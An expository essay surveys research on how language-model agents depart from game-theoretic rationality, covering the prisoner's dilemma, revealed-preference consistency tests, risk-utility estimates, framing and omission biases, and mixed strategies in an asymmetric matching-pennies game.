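# How language-model agents depart from game-theoretic rationality, and what this means for multi-agent simulation

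## What game theory predicts and what counts as a departure

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out systematically in 1944. Economists have since applied it to subjects such as auctions, wage bargaining and arms races. Theorists start with players whose preferences are known and work out what they would choose if each did as well as possible against the others.

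Since about 2023, researchers have been putting large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, into these situations as players. Some want to test how well a model reasons about other agents, and some want a cheap replacement for human subjects. Others are interested in commercial uses. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) counts more than 150 organisations that have adopted A2A, a standard that lets one company's software agent delegate tasks to another's or negotiate with it. All of these researchers face the difficulty that the models often depart from the theory's predictions, and often from human behaviour too.

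Economists' interest in language models as experimental subjects goes back largely to Horton (2023), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Aher and colleagues had already run a bargaining game on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, but Horton connected the idea to the way economists work. Economists take *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational individual of theory, endow it with money, information and preferences, and deduce what it would do. Horton proposed giving a language model, or *homo silicus*, the same endowments in writing and observing what it chooses. The first experiments repeated classic behavioural economics studies on GPT-3 and cost about 50 dollars. Horton wanted to learn about people, using the model for cheap pilot studies, but much of the later research is about the models themselves.

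### How a language model becomes a player

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. To make the model a player, an experimenter writes out the rules, the payoffs, the history of play and a question. A program then searches the reply for the name of an action. Here, a language-model agent is a model with a role, a goal and a set of possible actions, whose text output counts as its choice.

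*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the usual setup on a large scale, with 25 models and 38 games. In its prisoner's dilemma, each prompt contains the rules, the round number ("round 7 of 10") and all of both players' earlier moves, since the model has no other memory of them. The options appear in random order under abstract labels, because a word like "defect" has associations unrelated to the payoffs.

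Several settings change how the same model plays. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, with higher values giving more varied choices. At zero it always picks the most probable token, so a hundred runs of one prompt amount to roughly one observation. In a reasoning mode the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and can use them to compute an equilibrium or to decide against playing one.

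Training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, on examples written by people and often on human ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. In the February 2026 revision of their 2023 paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning describe this later training as a push towards cooperative, instruction-following behaviour. Such behaviour is sensible in an assistant but questionable in a competitive game such as poker.

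Finally, the prompt can include a persona, a description of the character the model should play. The persona may be demographic ("a 30-year-old male") or may state a goal ("You only care about your own payoff").

### Dominance, equilibrium and the last round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

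| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the opponent does. A player can work this out without knowing how the opponent thinks. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although both would earn 3 if they both cooperated.

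Many games have no dominant strategy, and some have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters each do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safe but brings a smaller prize. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the equilibrium concept loses much of its appeal when a game has several equilibria, because it no longer gives one answer. An experimenter who reports a "departure from equilibrium" in such a game has to specify which equilibrium, and why that was the one to expect.

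If the same two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know that there are ten, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round. The reasoning starts from the end. Both defect in round 10 because no later round can reward cooperation. Both also defect in round 9 because they know that cooperating then won't prevent defection in round 10. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who follow it earn 10 points each, whereas cooperating in every round would have earned them 30 each.

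The logic is sound, but it assumes that each player expects the other to follow it too. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting in every round earns 5 points in the first and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32. So cooperating in round 3 is not necessarily a mistake, because the agent may have a more accurate belief about its opponent than the equilibrium assumes. The economist Reinhard Selten accepted backward induction as theory but would not have followed it in a similar game, and he reported in 1978 that he had never met anyone who said they would.

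The equilibrium also depends on whether the last round is announced. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, a player can threaten to defect forever after the first betrayal. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − δ), while betrayal yields 5 now plus an expected δ/(1 − δ) afterwards, so cooperation can be sustained as an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half. Whether a cooperating model has departed from equilibrium can therefore depend on whether the prompt includes the words "of 10".

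### Randomising, noise and limited foresight

In matching pennies, Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses one if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where players choose among actions at random with set probabilities. Here both players show heads half the time. Theorists evaluate a mixed strategy by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

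Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and for such games there is a natural measure of how far play falls short. Let A be the matrix of Row's payoffs, p Row's probabilities and q Column's. The exploitability of the pair is

$$\max_i\,(Aq)_i \;-\; \min_j\,(p^{\mathsf T}A)_j .$$

Here max (Aq) is the most Row could earn on average by best-responding to q, and min (pᵀA) is the lowest average Column could hold Row to by best-responding to p. Exploitability is the difference between them, which is zero at equilibrium. Suppose Row shows heads 70 percent of the time and Column mixes evenly. Row averages 0 against an even mix, whatever Row plays. But if Column noticed Row's bias, Column would always show tails, and Row would average −0.4. Exploitability is therefore 0.4, all of it due to Row's bias. An experimenter needs many trials to estimate p,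 since a single "heads" is consistent with almost any mixture.

Behavioural game theorists have built models that require less of players than equilibrium does. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not think strategically and might show heads out of habit. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If a level-0 Row shows heads, a level-1 Column shows tails. A level-2 Row expects this and also shows tails.

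Quantal response drops the assumption that players always pick the best action. Better actions are more likely without being certain. In the usual form, the probability of action j is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_a e^{\lambda U_a}},$$

where U is expected utility and λ measures how sharply the player responds to it. Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a player who expects the other to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is worth 1.5 on average and defecting 3. With λ = 0.2 the player defects 57 percent of the time, with λ = 1 about 82 percent, and with λ = 3 about 99 percent. At no positive λ does cooperation reach one half, so noise alone cannot make a selfish player mostly cooperative. (The formula has the same shape as the one through which temperature acts on tokens. That should not tempt anyone to equate them, since temperature rescales the model's scores for words, and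 those need not track payoffs.)

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fit a model that combines level-k reasoning and quantal response to the choices of 22 language models, all at temperature 1. Their estimates include an average depth of reasoning, τ, and a scaling factor for how hard each game is. They object to scoring language models only by whether they reach Nash equilibrium, because that measures outcomes and not the reasoning behind them. This seems right. They also object that the equilibrium standard is circular because it assumes perfect rationality. That seems less convincing, since one can measure a player's distance from a benchmark without assuming that any player meets it.

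### The rational benchmark and the human benchmark

A model's behaviour can be compared with the equilibrium prediction (the rational benchmark) or with recorded human behaviour (the human benchmark). These standards differ because people depart from equilibrium too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, but people reject offers below roughly 30 percent of the sum at high rates (Teo, 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*). A model that accepts every offer therefore meets the rational benchmark but not the human one. That might suit someone building a purchasing agent, but someone piloting a study of fairness should discard the data.

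Teo suggests that human play equals the classical solution plus a correction, δ, that comes from people's limited capacity to compute. On famous games, Teo argues, a model produces the classical solution alone because it can retrieve the solution from its training text without computing anything. Teo's own review of fifteen studies only partly supports this. It finds models consistently "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people, but in the prisoner's dilemma, more cooperative play is further from the Nash equilibrium. In one of the reviewed studies, by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot games, compared with 37 percent for people. The equilibrium rate is zero, so the model was further from equilibrium than people were, even though the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games. The 65 percent rate is also too high to be explained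 by a selfish player making random errors.

The pattern has persisted since GPT-3.5. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several open models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time in a repeated game where people averaged 28.5 percent. A model that behaves differently from people is therefore not necessarily more rational.

### Four kinds of departure

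The economist Stefano DellaVigna sorted human departures from standard theory into nonstandard preferences, beliefs and decision making. For language models, it helps to split decision making in two, which gives four kinds of departure: goals, beliefs, execution and presentation.

A departure in goals means that the player values something other than the stated payoffs. The clearest evidence comes from dictator games, where one player chooses between two divisions of money and doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. Horton and colleagues offered models choices such as 600 for themselves and 400 for the other person, or 300 and 700. Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total, while Llama-3-70B leaned towards its own payoff. When told through a persona to care only about their own payoff, all four generally did so, which suggests that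 the unselfish defaults were not due to a failure to work out which option paid more.

A departure in beliefs means the player misjudges the others. The agent that defects from round 1 against tit-for-tat makes this mistake and forgoes 18 points over ten rounds. Even equilibrium play can be a belief error when the opponents are people or other models that do not play the equilibrium.

A departure in execution means that the player fails to carry out the strategy it has chosen. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an example from a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In nine replies Claude Haiku 5.5, playing Column, correctly stated the probabilities with which it should randomise, but then, instead of randomising, picked the action with the larger probability and gave that probability as its reason. In ten other replies the model, in the same role, worked out the equilibrium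 and then chose the opposite action for the sake of joint earnings, which looks like a departure in goals. A written reason doesn't prove what produced the choice, but the choices alone would be even less informative, because ten of one action and ten of the other look like a coin flip.

Auctions can test a model's execution separately from its beliefs about rivals. Albayaydh and Zhao used one in which bidding one's true valuation is a dominant strategy, so a bidder doesn't need to guess what rivals will do. One model bid exactly its valuation in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. These near misses suggest sloppy execution more than a different goal.

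A departure in presentation is a response to wording or order that leaves the game unchanged, for instance choosing whichever option comes first.

The method of Jia and colleagues can mistake one kind of departure for another because it treats the stated payoffs as the model's utilities. A model that deliberately maximises the joint total in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore look like a shallow or erratic reasoner, even though it may have reasoned well towards that goal.

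### The objection from unstated preferences

Many theorists would say that such a model has not departed from rationality. In game theory, payoffs are the players' own evaluations of the outcomes, including everything they care about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a grave misunderstanding to cite altruism as a counterexample to mutual defection. Players who care about each other are not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their monetary payoffs have the structure of one.

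Horton and colleagues use a utility function from Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin that gives weight w to the other player's payoff and 1 − w to the player's own. The weight w is ρ when the player is ahead and σ when the player is behind. With the payoffs from the table, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − ρ), so cooperating is better if ρ is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5σ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if σ is above 0.2. If both weights are above these thresholds, cooperation is the player's dominant strategy and it is rational to cooperate.

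So the objection shows that cooperation does not prove irrationality. But it matters less to someone running a simulation. If an agent is told to maximise its own points and maximises the total instead, it has not followed its instructions, however coherent its preferences are.

Critics have long complained that this move makes game theory empirically empty, since a theorist can always invent preferences to fit a choice. The remedy is to hold the invented preferences fixed and change the game. A player who weighs both payoffs equally (ρ = σ = 0.5) cooperates in the game above. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 10, that player should defect when it expects cooperation, because 10 and 0 make a larger total than 3 and 3. A model that expects cooperation and still cooperates is not maximising the total, so the theorist needs a different explanation. The philosopher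 Daniel Hausman has similarly proposed varying the game and the players' beliefs in human experiments to find out what the players care about. This is much easier with models, which can be tested on hundreds of variants without remembering any of them.

Reciprocity depends on what the other player could have done but chose not to do, and Francesco Guala has argued that standard utility theory offers no way to include this in the payoffs without an infinite regress. The choices of an agent that repays kindness may therefore fit no utility function over outcomes, even if the agent doesn't seem confused.

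The objection fails when a model's choice depends on how the options are presented. Suppose a model cooperates when cooperation is listed first and defects when it is listed second. The possible outcomes are the same in both prompts, so a utility function over outcomes ranks them the same way both times, whatever weights it uses.

A model whose choice depends on the order of the options could still be rational for two reasons, both of which an experimenter can rule out. The model might be indifferent and use the order to break the tie, in which case a small change in the payoffs should settle the choice. Or the order might help players coordinate. In a game with several equilibria, picking the first option is reasonable if the other player sees the same list and is likely to do the same, which is Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. An experimenter can exclude this explanation by using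 a game where coordination doesn't help, such as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between players who care only about their own payoffs.

Under John Broome's criterion, outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out defending an order effect as rational by treating "cooperating when it is listed first" and "cooperating when it is listed second" as different outcomes, since the order of a list gives no reason to prefer either. The criterion requires a prior idea of which preferences are rational, and it leaves some cases in doubt. Horton and colleagues asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, presenting each of four possible divisions in turn as the existing one. Labelling a division as the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. This could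 be a presentation effect or a reasonable reluctance to disrupt programmes already under way.

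## Tests of individual choice: consistency, risk and framing

Expected utility is a useful guide to play only if the player's utilities stay the same from one question to the next. The simplest way to test whether a language model's utilities are stable is to give it choices that involve no opponent and state every payoff and probability in the prompt. The model then doesn't have to predict another player's behavior, so a contradiction between two of its choices must come from its goals, its execution or how the options are presented.

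### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. On Monday, meat costs 10 points a unit and tomatoes cost 5, and the shopper buys 8 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 units of meat and 8 of tomatoes. Each basket uses all 100 points. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 80 points on Monday, so Monday's choice implies that the shopper prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only 80 points on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. No fixed ranking in which more food is better can produce both choices.

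Economists generalise this using p for the prices at a given choice and x for the basket chosen. Basket x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂ if x₂ was affordable when the shopper chose x₁ (p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁). If x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is also revealed preferred to x₃. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, then x₁ must have cost at least the full budget when the shopper chose x₂. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function could have produced it. A tester therefore doesn't need to know what the shopper likes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes the test for language models because it needs no answer key.

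Afriat also supplied a measure of how severe the contradictions are. It multiplies every budget by a factor e, between 0 and 1, before making the comparisons. The consistency index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected baskets cost 80 points, so the index is 0.8, which means, roughly, that the shopper wastes a fifth of the budget.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at randomly drawn prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model did 100 runs for each pair, making 10,000 decisions in total. The team also gave the tasks to 347 people in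 the United States. The table gives the average consistency index.

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9 percent of simulated shoppers who divided their points at random violated the axiom. So GPT-3.5 was very consistent in the original wording, and more consistent than people. Raising the temperature made no real difference.

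The third row gives results for a prompt that stated prices as the number of points that one unit costs, instead of the number of units that one point buys. The budgets were identical. In the sharing task, 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9, and the model tended to allocate more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. Having the model pick from a list of 11 divisions also lowered its scores. People became less consistent under both changes too, but their scores fell by less. In the list version, the model favoured the first and last entries. Chen and colleagues do not report varying the order of the options, so this could be a tendency to choose all-or-nothing divisions or just the ends of a list.

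GPT-3.5's fitted preferences varied much less across the four tasks than people's did. Chen and colleagues summarised each set of choices by a weight on one of the two goods and a curvature, which captures how willingly the chooser swaps one good for the other. For people, the weight ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and the curvature from 0.33 to 0.98. For GPT-3.5, the weight stayed between 0.50 and 0.51 and the curvature between 0.47 and 0.52. The model traded its own money against a stranger's at almost the same rate as it traded meat against tomatoes. This looks like one rule for dividing points between two columns of numbers, applied with little regard for what the numbers stood for. Such a rule easily passes Afriat's test, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has preferences about anything in particular.

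### Fitting a utility function

To estimate a model's utility function, researchers choose a formula with a few unknown parameters, collect many of the model's choices and find the parameter values that make those choices most probable. The parameters often include loss aversion, probability weighting and discounting. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people count a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. Someone with this loss aversion values a coin flip between winning 150 and losing 100 at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100, or −37.5, and refuses it although it pays 25 on average. Probability weighting allows for people who treat a 1 percent chance as if it were larger. Discounting reduces the value of later payments, so someone who is indifferent between 100 now and 110 in a month multiplies next month's money by about 0.91.

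Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo brought this approach to language models in 2024. In a review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) place their findings and several others between human biases and economic rationality. They also cite Goli and Singh's finding that models discount the future more steeply than people do, and note that the degree of risk and loss aversion depends on the model. A formula can match a set of choices without describing how the chooser arrived at them, and Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) say in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* that such fits have so far explained little.

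Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a more direct way to measure utility. They showed 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, pairs of portfolios with different expected returns and standard deviations (the usual measure of how much a return varies). The models had to answer with a single token, A or B, without reasoning first. A model's internal scores for tokens need not track payoffs, but with a one-letter answer it is possible to check whether they do. Seven of the models were open, so Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for A and B directly and see how well this formula explained the difference:

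$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2).$$

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is risk aversion. The team tested the open models on 680 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. For the five closed models, they sampled 20 answers to each of 400 pairs, again in both orders.

In the open models, the formula accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in scores on pairs chosen to make the estimates precise, and 48 to 71 percent on randomly drawn pairs. Even on the random pairs, the scores had a lot of structure for a system that produces one letter without deliberating.

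All 12 models were averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Differences within this range can change which portfolio a model should choose. For example, if one portfolio returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 and another returns 14 percent with a standard deviation of 40, the second is better when β is below 4/796, or about 0.005. Based on their estimated β, GPT-4o mini (0.004) should take the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o (0.007) the safer one.

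These numbers can change with the wording of the prompt, so it would be rash to treat them as fixed traits. Buchanan and Foster tried two other phrasings on the open models. Presenting the same facts in a compact table moved Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk neutrality. That change is larger than the gap between the most and least risk-averse of the 12 models. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across the phrasings. It therefore seems misleading to speak of "the model's risk attitude" for Llama 3.1 8B, though fair for Gemma 4.

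The same experiment also tested whether the models' choices were consistent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Rankings of three portfolios were seldom cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), though Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the implied ranking only 86 percent of the time. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money, because a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it holds the portfolio it started with.

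The models did much worse when both portfolios were identical. A chooser with no bias would split evenly between A and B, but most of the models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since either letter yields the same portfolio, but results in their own appendix undermine that argument. When the order of the portfolios was swapped, the seven open models still picked the same position in 14 percent of the pairs that traded return against risk. The figure was 42 percent when the two portfolios had about equal utility, and zero in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. Position therefore affects choices when the options are close in value, which is a problem for games such as matching pennies, whose equilibrium leaves each player exactly indifferent between the two actions.

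When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller open models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates imply that the first position was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second.

They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change, the models ranged from 0.122 (Gemma 4) to 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B). An index of 0.122 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. But the index favors models that respond weakly to differences in utility. Gemma 4's scores respond nearly 40 times as strongly to such differences as Llama's do, so the same disturbance has a far larger effect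 on its index. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama that differed only in how strongly they were meant to respond, the index was 0.948 for the weakest responder and 0.496 for the strongest.

They also used that training to test whether they could give a model a risk attitude of their choosing, and they succeeded. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained towards a β of 0.0045 had a β of 0.00456 on pairs it had not seen, and its preference for one letter between identical portfolios almost vanished. This may be the most useful of these results for anyone building a simulation, because the experimenter can know the players' utilities in advance, at least for portfolios.

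### Framing effects that people share

Sun and colleagues tested whether the context of a purchase changes what a model buys. Their 12 models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In about 140,000 trials, the model chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, with the two versions presented in both orders. Some prompts added a cue suggesting pleasure, such as buying a treat after a small reward, and others added a cue suggesting practicality, such as an ordinary purchase for no special reason. Marketing researchers have found that pleasure cues move people towards the premium version and practical cues move them towards the standard one.

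Every model was more likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and on average more than twice as likely. The treat cue raised premium choices by 248 percent relative to its practical counterpart, while paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised them by 36 percent.

Some of this behavior is arguably reasonable, because someone who mentions a treat has told the model something about what they want. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences. The gift card is a cleaner case. The prompt said that the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way, so the source of the money gives little reason to want better jam. The gift card also had the smallest effect of the five types of cue, so the effect of presentation alone is probably nearer to 36 percent than to a doubling.

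According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested, a pleasure cue makes a buyer care less about price and more about quality. They measured both sensitivities in ten of the models by varying price and quality separately. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes, close to the 25 percent expected if each change were equally likely to go in either direction. The models therefore made human-like purchases without the changes in weighting that are supposed to explain them in people. The comparison with people is indirect, because the team took the human pattern from theory and earlier studies and did not ask people the same questions.

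Such effects do not always fade as models improve. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with known human biases in 17.8 to 57.3 percent of cases. Larger size reduced bias by up to 39.5 percent. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest, and reasoning made two of the four Qwen 3 models more sensitive.

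### Omission bias and the pull of "no"

People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias was stronger in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 than in people. Their first study compared the models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, varied the wording and used everyday problems from Reddit.

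The rewording matters because two different biases can produce the same answer. For example, a person may hate their job but help many people by doing it. "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" offer that person the same choice with the answers reversed. A chooser who prefers inaction answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A chooser who only favors the word "no" contradicts itself by answering "no" to both.

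The models showed both biases. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for the first, from dilemmas about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. An experimenter who used only dilemmas where altruism meant carrying on as before would have concluded that the models were almost always altruistic.

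The preference for "no" looks more like a quirk of the models. On the Reddit problems, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to training by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Since Centaur had also gone through extra training, the biases seem to come from what chatbot training rewards, not from further training as such. The comparison covered only one family of models, though, and would be worth repeating on others.

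A later comparison suggests that not all models share this reluctance to act. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5 percent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 percent. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini did 40.1 percent of the time. "Yes" meant acting in both questions, so a model that disliked acting would look the same as one that favoured the answer "no". The two models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them.

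Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold, because the presentation of the options had biased them. Any measurement of a model's altruism or caution that relies on a single prompt may be biased in the same way.

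### When the odds depend on someone else

Every task so far either stated the odds or involved none, but in a game the player has to estimate the odds of what the other players will do. Suppose a shared stag in a stag hunt is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. A risk-neutral player should hunt stag only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same. An experimenter might be able to use a fitted β to work out how much more confidence a cautious model would need, but β doesn't measure how likely the model thinks the other hunter is to hunt stag.

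Generosity has the same problem. The stranger in Chen and colleagues' sharing task had to accept whatever the model gave, so a near-equal split reflects the model's goals, or at least its rule for splitting points. In the ultimatum game the other player can refuse, so a selfish proposer who fears refusal may make the same offer as a generous one. Some biases, such as anchoring on an opening offer, appear only when there is a bargaining partner. A model could therefore pass every consistency test in this section and still play badly because it wrongly predicts what its opponent will do.

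## One-shot games that require randomising

In some games, a player's main risk is that the opponent will predict their move. A goalkeeper who knows that a penalty taker always shoots left will dive left, and a tax office that audits the same firms every year leaves the rest free to cheat. As in matching pennies, a player has to work out the right probability for each move (a mixed strategy) and then randomise accordingly, and a model can fail at either step. Joshua Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* tests the two steps separately.

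### A game in which a bigger prize should change nothing

The game is a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt gave to human subjects in 2001. The table lists the prizes as multiples of a base amount u, with Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | ku, u | u, 2u |
| **Row plays Bottom** | u, 2u | 2u, u |

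Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants them to differ. The multiplier k affects only one of Row's prizes.

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then earns, on average,

$$\text{Left: } pu + 2(1-p)u = (2-p)u, \qquad \text{Right: } 2pu + (1-p)u = (1+p)u .$$

Column is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which requires p = 1/2. Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns

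$$\text{Top: } kqu + (1-q)u = (1+(k-1)q)\,u, \qquad \text{Bottom: } qu + 2(1-q)u = (2-q)\,u ,$$

and these are equal when q = 1/k.

So Row should play Top half the time whatever the prize for it, and a bigger prize should instead make Column play Left less often. If Row favoured Top because the prize had grown, Column would always play Right. In equilibrium, raising the prize from 2u to 8u increases Row's average earnings only from 1.5u to 1.875u. Most people's intuition is that Row should play Top more often when the prize grows. Goeree and Holt's subjects followed that intuition, and 96 percent of those playing Row chose Top when k was 8.

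### What the models chose

Foster gave the game to three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each model played both roles, with k at 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 hypothetical dollars. Each decision took place in a new conversation. The prompt listed the earnings but did not mention randomising or include any instruction to maximise earnings.

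Each prompt used neutral letters for the actions and had 12 variants, which combined three pairs of letters, two ways of assigning them to actions and two listing orders. The open models answered each variant 40 times and the commercial models 10 times. The open models played with reasoning on and off, and the commercial models only with it on. The table shows the results with reasoning on, in percent.

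| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

At k = 8, the models playing Row were about as far from equilibrium as people were. Reasoning did not bring them closer, and it moved Qwen3.8 and Nemotron further away. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65 percent of replies at k = 8 and Nemotron in 55 percent.

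Top can still be the right choice, because on average it pays more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than 1/k of the time. With a base prize of 100 dollars and k = 8, a Row player facing Haiku would average about 217 dollars from Top and 183 from Bottom. Against Gemini, which never played Left, Top would pay 100 and Bottom 200. Gemini playing against itself would therefore average about 101 dollars as Row, compared with 187.50 in equilibrium.

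Gemini's written reasons suggest how this happens. Foster read 68 randomly drawn replies, including ten from Gemini in each role. In eight of the ten Row replies, Gemini judged Left likely enough to make Top worthwhile. In all ten Column replies, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, and chose Right. These beliefs cannot both be correct. They fit level-k reasoning, with Gemini at level 1 as Row (assuming Column is equally likely to choose Left or Right) and level 2 as Column.

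Gemini also sometimes recognised the experiment. At the 100-dollar prize, it named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8. So if Gemini plays this game like a person, that isn't independent evidence that it resembles people.

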